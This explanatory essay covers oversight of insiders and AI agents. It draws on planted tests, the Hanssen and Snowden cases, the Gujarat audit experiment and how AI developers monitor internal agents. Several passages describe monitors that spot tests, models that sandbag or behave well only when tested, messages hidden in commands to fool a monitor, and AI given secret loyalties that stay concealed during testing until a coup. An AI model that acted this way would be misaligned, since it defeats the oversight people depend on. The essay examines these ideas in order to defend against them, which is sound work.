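A company can test an AI monitor in much the same way. It takes the log of an ordinary task, adds a few lines in which the AI agent copies customer records to an outside server, and checks whether the monitor flags the violation. The monitor isn't paid, but the company can use the results to choose between monitors or to train one. Rahman's arithmetic is still useful for training. If one log in ten contains a violation, a model that always answers "nothing wrong" is right 90% of the time, so rewarding every right answer equally would do little to encourage close reading. A developer can instead give a larger reward for catching a violation and penalise false alarms.

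Planting the violation through the agent, as Rahman does through Friday, is riskier because the company's instruction to misbehave may end up in the log that the monitor reads. The monitor could then report the violation without checking anything. The company also has to keep its list of planted violations where neither the agents nor the monitor can open it.

The test should also do no damage. Rahman suggests asking the worker for a harmless change, such as wearing different socks, instead of asking him to shirk. A company could run the test on invented customer records, or edit a copy of the log after the task has finished.

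The people who review the monitor's alerts may need testing even more. A security officer who gets 200 alerts a day, nearly all of them false, is in the same position as the supervisor with the honest cashier, and may start dismissing them unread. The company can mix in planted alerts and record which ones she passes to someone with the authority to act. The airport's figures suggest that it would need about 100 planted alerts to compare reviewers even roughly. At one a week that would take about two years, so the company would have to plant them much more often.

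She should learn that an alert was planted as soon as she responds, so that nobody shuts down a server over an invented theft. But Buser and colleagues mention that at airports, a screener who sees that a bag contains no planted image may wrongly assume it is safe.

### Tests and stings

Staff may see planted tests as entrapment, which means inducing people to do wrong when they weren't already inclined to. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, discussed this in *Control & Computer Security* (2025), a public conversation about what AI developers can learn from how governments guard against insiders. He thought it would be highly unusual to pick an employee at random and try to get him to hand over classified information. Investigators would normally need reasonable suspicion first. Kelly added that employees have constitutional rights, which AI models lack.

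But Kelly had no objection to some tests on people nobody suspects. The TSA tries to get weapons past its own screeners, and employers send their staff fake phishing emails. Kelly had fallen for one himself, and had never heard of anyone losing a job over it. A planted shortage is more like these tests than like a sting, because the supervisor only has to report that £20 is missing, and nobody tempts him to steal.

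The owner can also tell her staff that she runs tests, as the European airport did. Rahman's contract works even if the supervisor knows exactly how often she plants a shortage, as long as he doesn't know when. Telling staff doesn't entirely prevent damage to trust, since some people will resent any secret test, probably more so if the penalty for failing is lost money rather than an afternoon of training.

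The harmless version of the test also can't show whether the supervisor takes bribes. When the owner plants a shortage, no thief offers him £5 to ignore it, so a supervisor who counts carefully and then sells his silence to real thieves would pass every test. To catch him, she would have to send someone posing as a thief to offer him a bribe, which is much closer to the kind of sting that Kelly thought required suspicion. Some American police departments have gone that far without suspicion. Rahman cites investigators who dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand them in with all the money.

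With an AI monitor, a company can run both kinds of test on the same day. It can plant a violation in a log, then make a second copy of that log with an added message from the agent asking the monitor not to report the violation.

### A monitor that recognises the test

An AI monitor that recognised planted violations might report only those, and its excellent test results would then reveal nothing about its ordinary work.

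Human screeners can already recognise some tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene. In earlier interviews with nine other screeners, some complained of weapons placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers worried that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. An AI monitor could pick up clues that people overlook, such as invented customer names that are slightly too tidy.

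Tests can still work when the monitor recognises some of them, but the reward has to be larger. Suppose the supervisor can spot a third of the planted shortages at a glance, perhaps because the owner leaves the drawer open. He collects those rewards without counting. On the remaining evenings the chance of a planted shortage is about 1 in 14.5, so the smallest reward that gets him to count rises from £10 to about £14.50. If he could recognise all of them, no reward would get him to count.

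The principal can also make the tests harder to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that 65% of images looked flawed or implausible when a weapon was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was projected onto a bag. A company could start from real logs of its agents' work and change as little as possible. It could then ask the monitor, or another model, to sort planted violations from real ones. If the model does no better than guessing, that is some evidence that the tests are realistic, but the model could also be answering wrongly on purpose to hide its ability.

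A better check, which Buser and colleagues used, is to compare the test scores with results from another source. For an AI monitor, the company could take violations that staff discovered in some other way, such as through a customer's complaint, and check the logs to see whether the monitor flagged them at the time. Most companies will probably have only a few such cases, and these won't include violations that nobody discovered.

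## Hanssen, Snowden and the trusted employee

Some violations by insiders stay hidden for decades. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, on and off, from 1979 to 2001 while working in counterintelligence at the FBI, the US agency that catches foreign spies inside the country. Edward Snowden copied secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and gave them to journalists in 2013. Hanssen sold secrets, whereas Snowden said he wanted the public to know about government surveillance, and many people regard him as a whistleblower. But both men used access their employers had given them in ways nobody was checking.

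### A spy among the spy catchers

The main public account of Hanssen's career is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Office of the Inspector General, the watchdog of the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI. It is an unclassified summary of a much longer secret report. Hanssen, a qualified accountant and former Chicago police officer, looked like a good recruit when he joined the FBI in 1976. Three years later he offered his services to Soviet military intelligence. He eventually gave Moscow thousands of pages on subjects such as nuclear war plans and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed.

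In 1985 Hanssen wrote to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, and named three of its officers who were working for the Americans. Pluta explains in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, the FBI's sworn statement of its case against Hanssen, that he did this to protect himself, because a KGB officer working for the Americans might have exposed him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer also spying for Moscow, had betrayed the same three men a few months before.

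Hanssen had no trouble following the FBI's hunt for him. People often say that the FBI ordered him to lead it, but the Inspector General's summary mentions no such order. In 1987 he became a supervisor in the unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, and the next year, according to Pluta, he gave the KGB the FBI's top-secret review of allegations that Soviet spies had penetrated US intelligence. In 1999 he searched the FBI's case database and came across the investigation into his own spying. Within a day he had the name of its suspect, a CIA officer. Hanssen had stopped spying in 1991 but started again, partly because he needed money and partly, he said, to "save" the innocent man by warning Moscow.

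### The wrong suspect

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and the CIA lost nearly every important source they had in the Soviet intelligence services. The FBI set up a six-person task force, which found that document controls were too poor to show who in the FBI had known about its two most important sources. The task force therefore investigated nobody, and in 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In 1991 the two agencies formed a joint team. Its final report listed 40 CIA employees with access to the compromised operations, but the team made no such list for the FBI.

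After arresting Ames in 1994, the FBI kept looking for another spy and soon decided that he too worked at the CIA. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* tells the story of Brian Kelley, the man the FBI settled on. Kelley had uncovered the case against Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying, and someone had tipped off the Russians. Kelley says that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, but the leak had come from Hanssen.

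The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and invented a pretext for giving him a lie-detector test, which he passed. Then an FBI agent posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. According to his lawyer, the investigators took both results as proof of how good a spy he was. They apparently hadn't decided beforehand what an innocent person would do, and a planted test can't clear anyone unless the tester has done that.

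CBS News reported that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, but the CIA still suspended him. He spent a year and a half at home, or 21 months according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. In 2000 the FBI obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of the spy's voice, and someone at the FBI recognised it as Hanssen's. David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that he would do nothing differently. The FBI claims that Hanssen steered the hunt towards the CIA.

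The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed that the CIA officer had been an understandable suspect at first. It blamed the FBI for continuing to focus on him and for never opening even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees during the search. Justice Department prosecutors were supposed to be an outside check, but the FBI sent them a 70-page report that expressed no doubts, although several of its senior managers had serious ones. The FBI had left out the weaknesses in its evidence and the setbacks in its investigation, so the prosecutors couldn't weigh those doubts.

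### The checks that nobody made

The FBI's database could record who searched for what. Hanssen ran thousands of searches in it, including repeated ones for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. Nobody noticed, because the FBI reviewed these records only after someone made an allegation. In *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser*, the FBI's head of security pointed out that Hanssen hadn't needed to hack the system, because his ordinary permissions were enough.

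The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances. He put much of the cash the KGB paid him in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. His only background reinvestigation came after 20 years, and the investigators mostly spoke to references he had chosen. He later told the Inspector General's staff that proper financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure.

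In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dropped the matter, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on. Hanssen once broke into his colleagues' computers, then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. Years later, technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, and he told the security manager that he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Neither computer incident went into his security file. *Escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, failed each time, so nobody could assess the incidents together.

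Some warnings about Hanssen may not have deserved an investigation. Earl Pitts, another FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, had suggested looking at Hanssen. William Webster, a former FBI director who led an outside review of the bureau's security, told PBS that he didn't really blame the FBI for not following this up, because Pitts had only a vague impression that Hanssen was a little strange.

Webster's panel, the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, was harsher about the FBI as a whole. Its report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), found that staff often saw security as an obstacle to their work and to promotion. After the attacks of September 2001, senior managers removed some access restrictions from the database Hanssen had exploited, because the restrictions were slowing the investigation. They did this essentially without consulting the FBI's security staff. The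 change may have made sense, but it came months after Hanssen's arrest, which suggests how quickly people can set aside a security lesson when work is urgent. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that a follow-up review by the Inspector General found better security but unfinished repairs.

### What an administrator can reach

Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii, through a contractor, as a system administrator. Administrators install, repair and back up an organisation's computers. An ordinary analyst can open only the files she needs for her work. An administrator sets up those limits and copies the files to another machine when a server fails, so he can open nearly everything on the server unless the organisation takes special care to prevent it. Copying 10,000 files in a night looks suspicious if an analyst does it, but an administrator may be making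 a backup. He may also be able to alter the log that records the copying.

Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* reported that Snowden ran an internal site for sharing documents, which let him move files freely. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had this kind of access in parts of the network, and The Washington Times (2013) noted that most of them were contractors. Rappler reported that Alexander also admitted the theft had raised no red flags. The NSA had carefully limited what most of its staff could see but relied on its administrators to be honest.

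While interviewing Steve Kelly, the retired FBI agent, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that Snowden had also asked colleagues for their passwords. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues into sharing them. Kelly didn't want to discuss the facts of the case, but said that a borrowed password would no longer be enough to get in, because secure systems now require a second proof of identity.

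Alexander announced a *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. An administrator would need another administrator present to open or move key information, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people came. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security expert Schneier quotes a report that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to change, and compares the new rule to locking the barn after the horse has escaped.

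### What the remedies cost

Accountants have long relied on *separation of duties*, which divides a job so that nobody can both do something wrong and hide it. In the shop, the cashier who takes the money shouldn't also write up the day's total. At the NSA, an administrator who moves files would have no power to change access limits or edit logs. Dividing jobs costs money and causes delays, and a small company may have only one person who understands the server. Separation also fails if the people sharing the job collude.

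The two-person rule makes theft much harder if the organisation picks the pairs. Suppose one administrator in 1,000 would steal files given the chance. The chance that both people in a random pair would do so is about one in a million, though it is higher if friends can choose to work together. But if 1,000 administrators each spend two hours a day on sensitive work, watching them takes 2,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 250 people. The watcher may also stop paying attention, like the supervisor with the honest cashier.

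The choice of second person also matters. Alexander wanted both people to have comparable authority and experience, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. A junior colleague might not dare to object, and a guard who doesn't understand the commands on the screen can confirm only that someone typed them. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) argued that the rule would mainly make whistleblowing harder. Such a control stops both thieves and whistleblowers, so staff who discover wrongdoing need another safe way to report it.

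Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people out. Kelly describes investigators who check an applicant's history back to the age of eighteen and question the neighbours. He adds that vetting has to continue after hiring, because people run into money trouble, have problems at home or come to resent their employer. Repeated vetting produces false alarms, which is partly why the FBI's leaders rejected random polygraph tests after Ames's arrest. If a test caught 80% of spies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest staff, an agency with one spy among 10,000 employees would flag about 200 innocent people and still have a one in five chance of missing the spy.

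Access logs are cheaper, but someone other than the people they record has to keep and read them. Most entries are ambiguous, since a counterintelligence officer has good reasons to open files about spies, but a few are clearly suspicious. Hanssen kept searching the FBI's database for his own address, which he would have struggled to explain. The Inspector General recommended software that looks for employees who use the database to find out whether they are under investigation. Even after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI relied on the agent in charge of each case, rather than a third party, to check who had opened its files.

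In an *insider-threat programme*, a small team assumes that a disloyal employee is already inside and looks for him. Kelly says that the US government began extending these programmes to all its agencies after Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave secret files to WikiLeaks, and that it had not finished when Snowden's leak came. The team sees data from every part of the organisation, so it can connect an employee's debt, a strange search and a complaint from a colleague. Kelly thinks the team should be somewhat separate from the security department, much as a company's audit committee is separate from its managers. The Inspector General likewise wanted a permanent FBI unit that would ask every day whether a spy had got in.

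A team like this is much smaller than the vetting staff, but it needs access to nearly everything, so a disloyal member could do enormous harm, and the job would appeal to a spy like Hanssen. No one knows how well the programmes work, either. Kelly said there was no measuring stick for comparing governments, and only the cases that somebody caught reach the news.

All of this makes work less pleasant. Kelly couldn't take his phone into the office and never worked from home during the Covid pandemic. He said that many security breaches begin with honest people taking shortcuts. Stricter rules may therefore produce more harmless violations, which are a nuisance to investigate and make a spy's violations harder to notice.

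### Employees who direct AI agents

These remedies all depend on knowing who did what, which is harder when an AI agent works under an employee's account. Suppose the log shows that her account copied 4,000 customer files to an outside server. She may have told the agent to do it, or the agent may have chosen to do it as a step in an innocent task. An outsider could also have hidden an instruction in a document the agent read. To tell which happened, the company needs to keep her exact instructions and everything the agent read where neither she nor the agent can edit them.

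Agents can also weaken the two-person rule without anybody meaning to break it. If an engineer's agent writes a change to the payment system and the engineer approves it, the log shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person took part. The company should count an agent and the employee who directs it as one person, and ask somebody else to approve the change.

A junior employee's agent can do only what her permissions allow, though it may work much faster than she does. Senior people have wider permissions, but their need for others to carry out their orders has often restrained them. Suppose the head of a company wants to falsify a year of safety records and needs 20 employees to help. If each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a regulator, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along with it is about 12%.

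Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so if the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that 20 copies all comply could be close to 90%. The head of the company can also reword a refused request and try again. This is riskier with people, who remember the first attempt and may talk about it. At an AI developer, he might switch to a helpful-only model, which wouldn't refuse.

### The argument about coups

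Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied similar reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and many coups have failed because soldiers didn't obey or officials stopped turning up for work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems more capable than humans could do these people's jobs, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

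They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty to himself, which they would hide during testing and act on once the army was using them. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could resist. The second is Hanssen's case on a much larger scale, because every system the army had bought would be secretly loyal to the project's head.

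Their proposed safeguards resemble the ones for employees. Developers should set rules against using AI to seize power and enforce them against their own leaders. They should also have their models audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has a monopoly. Governments should limit their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make it harder for the head of one company to take control of an army through its machines.

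The argument depends on governments handing much of their power to machines, and armies may insist on keeping people in command even when machines fight better. A plotter would also face rivals with capable AI systems of their own. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so we can't estimate its likelihood from past cases. But waiting for a first case would be a poor way to settle the question, and some of the safeguards, such as logging what senior staff ask of a model, are worth having to guard against ordinary fraud.

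Other safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing a powerful model with more parties prevents a monopoly but also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal it. A rule against helping with coups is easy to apply when a general asks for a plan to surround parliament, but much harder to apply in a disputed election, when both sides claim to be defending the constitution. And a model that refuses illegitimate orders from its developer's leaders might also refuse legitimate ones, such as an order to shut down for repairs.

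### AI models that watch staff

AI models could also make safeguards against disloyal employees much cheaper. Instead of a second administrator, an AI monitor could read every command an administrator types, hold the most dangerous ones until a person has checked them, and quietly flag others for later review. It could also investigate the hundreds of minor alerts a security team never has time for.

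A company could go further and take dangerous powers away from its staff. An administrator would ask an AI agent to repair a server instead of opening it herself, and could not read the files on it. AI models could also write the detailed access limits that most organisations avoid because they are so tedious to set up. On this view, good security has mostly been too much work for people, and cheap AI labour could solve much of the problem.

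An AI monitor might plausibly have caught Snowden, whose copying was hard to tell from his normal work without reading it closely. The argument is less convincing for Hanssen. Simple software could have flagged an FBI agent who kept searching for his own name, and the FBI already had the records, but it lacked people willing to suspect a colleague. An AI monitor might have sent its alert to the same supervisors who believed his story about the colour printer, or to investigators already sure that the spy was at the CIA.

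Staff can also try to fool the monitor, for instance by hiding a message to it in a command. An employee has fewer chances to practise than an outside hacker, since he may lose his job after one failed attempt. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions is in a stronger position, because he could tell it to ignore certain accounts. The company should therefore apply the two-person rule to changes in those instructions, including any the head of security requests.

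The monitor would also learn a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. Messages at work mention illnesses, divorces, job interviews and plans to join a union. An AI monitor can read all of these messages and draw inferences from them, while a human guard could read only some and would forget most of what he read. An employee who collects documents because she suspects her managers of fraud may look like one who is about to sell them. If staff know that a machine reads every message, some will stop voicing doubts even to each other, and the company will hear about fewer of its own mistakes.

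The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Once the duties for such systems apply, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer might argue that a program checking commands for signs of theft evaluates the commands rather than the workers. That argument is hard to make for a program that profiles each employee, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The Act also bans most AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work.

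An employer can reduce the intrusion by hiding names from the reviewers until two people agree that an alert is serious. It can also exclude messages to lawyers, union representatives and regulators from monitoring. A thief could use those channels too, so an employer that protects them has to accept missing some thefts.

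## The Gujarat audit experiment: who pays the auditor

The FBI and the NSA mostly relied on their own staff to catch disloyal insiders. A company that has to satisfy outsiders usually hires an independent firm to audit it, so the auditor's income depends on the company it is checking. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor, in an experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

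### Buying a clean report

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

Audit firms had a reason to be lenient, despite rules against cheating that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. A firm that lost a client under the three-year limit could still look for others, and a reputation for leniency would help it find them.

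Low prices suggested that many auditors weren't measuring anything. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. The regulator thought the reports were useless as evidence and gave them only a cursory review.

### Four changes at once

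The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. For those 233 factories, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.
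- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The experiment ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues compare the repeat readings to the planted faults in Rahman's contract. Nobody had to plant anything here, because pollution varies on its own and an auditor who made up his readings couldn't know what the college would find.

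The higher fee did not make honesty especially profitable. The researchers estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average.

### How the false reports came to light

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest results were for dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of the factories as just inside the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the colleges found 19% in that range.

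Normal week-to-week changes in a factory's emissions could explain a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and another measurement, but not why the auditors' readings clustered in a narrow band just under the limit. Auditors reported some factories as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It reduced the excess of readings just inside the limit by 69%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just inside the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

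### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which is about a fifth of the typical gap between a reading and the average. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

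The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from accurate reports. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits would probably have given the factories little reason to clean up.

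### Which change made the difference

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some might not have worked alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no repeat checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If repeat checks are the only change, the factory still chooses its auditor, and auditors can still win clients by being lenient.

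Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better firms volunteering for the new system, or from extra income making a firm more honest in all its audits.

The evidence is weaker for two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the surprise visits from the colleges. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as factories cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but it started for all of them at once, so something else that happened to this group at the same time could have caused the jump. Auditors under the old system also seem to have become more accurate after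 a surprise visit.

Vannutelli's findings on municipal auditors suggest that assigning auditors at random matters. On payment, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

The researchers put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The colleges might also need checking, because the researchers warn that the results could weaken after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

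### Village roads in Indonesia

A regulator could also send its own auditors, or ask the people who would benefit from honest work to do the monitoring. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared these approaches in 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with public grants, typically of about $8,800. He told randomly chosen villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

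He separately chose villages at random, regardless of whether they were due for an audit, and sent out hundreds of invitations to the village meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and project staff read a summary of the replies at the meetings.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Olken used local prices and wages from other surveys to estimate what each road should have cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent. Some material is lost without theft, such as sand that blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads to measure these losses. His estimates of the total missing depend on the adjustment for these losses, but comparisons between villages depend on it much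 less.

| Measure | Missing from the road project | Missing from materials | Missing from unskilled wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain government audit | 19.2%, against 27.7% without | 16.2%, against 24.0% | 23.1%, against 31.2% |
| Invitations | 23.0%, against 25.2% without | 22.1%, against 20.9% | 18.0%, against 36.9% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 22.8%, against 25.2% without | 18.0%, against 20.9% | 26.7%, against 36.9% |

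The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The evidence for this is borderline for the roads alone but stronger when Olken includes related work such as culverts and retaining walls. He measured the roads before the final audits, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the losses.

Inviting villagers reduced the theft of wages but had little effect overall. Olken's explanation is that labourers came to the meetings to protect their own pay, while nobody had as strong a reason to check the materials, which made up most of the budget.

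Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, a later paper with the same main title as Olken's, build on his experiment and argue that his average hides a larger effect. They find that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages with no audit planned, but that the effect disappeared where an audit was planned. Of the 401 villages that received invitations, 190 were also due for an audit, according to the village groups listed in J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. If Gonzalez and colleagues are right, adding one monitor can lead another to stop making an effort. An AI developer's staff might likewise leave a problem for the outside auditors to find.

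Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but they were usually procedural, such as a missing receipt, and seldom proof of theft. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. The officials may have wanted reliable workers, or they may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't examine.

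### Who chooses and pays an AI developer's auditor

Several proposals for auditing AI developers try to avoid Gujarat's old system. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites Duflo and colleagues in warning that auditors chosen and paid by developers will want repeat business. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it. A separate board would monitor the auditors and could discipline them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that auditors not selected by the developer get early access to new models.

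The board in *Outsider Oversight* could also make developers change auditors regularly. Gujarat already had such a rule, and its auditors still falsified readings. Rotation ends an auditor's cosy relationship with one client, but it doesn't help much if the next client also wants a lenient auditor.

One argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But reputation is a weaker safeguard when an auditor depends on keeping a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a specialist auditor may have hardly any other clients to turn to.

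The small number of developers also makes random assignment harder. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and the developer will worry about showing its secrets to a firm it didn't choose. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. A regulator could draw an auditor at random from a vetted list, keep it in place for several years, and give the developer no say in its renewal.

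No publicly known arrangement for AI evaluators combines random assignment, a common pool of funds and pay tied to repeat checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes assessments in December 2025 as voluntary and covered by confidential contracts, with evaluators depending on developers for access and sometimes for money. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and doesn't require anyone other than the developer to pay until the third, a level it considers very difficult to achieve at present.

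More recent plans leave much of the choice to developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must retain an outside auditor every year, so they hire their own auditors, as in Gujarat's old system.

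Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to the experiment's reformed payment system, because taxpayers, not the developer, fund them. But they still need the developer's cooperation to see unreleased models. If the developer decides whether to invite them back, they can have the same reason to be lenient as a paid evaluator who wants another contract.

### What a second auditor can recheck

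Repeat checks would be expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that even its most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Fully repeating one audit in five would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of each audit. The largest developers could probably afford that, but qualified people may be harder to find than the money. Gujarat had engineering colleges that knew how to take the readings and didn't compete with the auditors for these clients.

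Rechecks would also be too rare for anyone to learn much about an individual AI auditor. In Gujarat, a team could audit 15 factories a year with three visits to each, so repeating a fifth of its visits would test it nine times a year. But an AI auditor with one client and one audit a year would wait five years, on average, for its first recheck. It would be better for the second auditor to repeat small parts of every audit.

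A second auditor could recheck many parts of an audit. They could count how many AI agents the developer's monitor covers, try the same forbidden action from an agent's account, or see whether anyone answered last month's alerts. If the developer keeps complete logs, both auditors can examine the same events, whereas the colleges in Gujarat had to measure smoke on a different day from the first auditors. A common fund could then pay auditors partly for accuracy on these points.

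The findings could still be as limited as those in Java, where auditors mostly found faults in the paperwork. At the lowest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. Two auditors who read the same inaccurate document will agree with each other, and an accuracy bonus would reward both.

An AI agent's intentions are the hardest thing to recheck. The colleges could take another sample of the same waste water, but nobody can measure an agent's intentions in this way. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a second auditor running the same tests will get the same reassuring result. A later incident doesn't show that the first auditor was careless or dishonest either, since a careful auditor might have missed the same sign.

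A regulator could partly avoid this problem with planted faults like Rahman's. It could secretly train a model to pursue a harmful aim, include it among ordinary models given to several auditors, and pay more to the auditors who found it. Unlike the colleges, the regulator would know the right answer without measuring anything. But auditors might become good at finding the kinds of aim that regulators know how to plant, and still miss one that arose by accident in training.

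## How AI developers monitor the agents they use themselves

Auditors at an AI developer would spend much of their time on the system the developer already uses to monitor its own agents. Developers don't publish complete descriptions of these systems, so *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) pieces together a typical one from safety policies, risk reports, laws and other public documents, many of them by Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, and no real company necessarily has all of the safeguards described.

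### A monitor, a filter and a few reviewers

The AI monitor is usually one of the company's most capable models. It reads the record of an agent's whole session, including the engineer's instructions, the agent's commands and their results. It also reads the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If an agent was told to speed up a slow database and also copied a customer list, the monitor should flag the session.

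Monitors flag far more cases than people can read, so other software discards common false alarms and summarises the rest. A small team examines a minority of these cases in depth and escalates the serious ones to the staff who handle security incidents.

Anthropic described its own monitoring in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff were using internally. A filter discarded 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or roughly seven a day.

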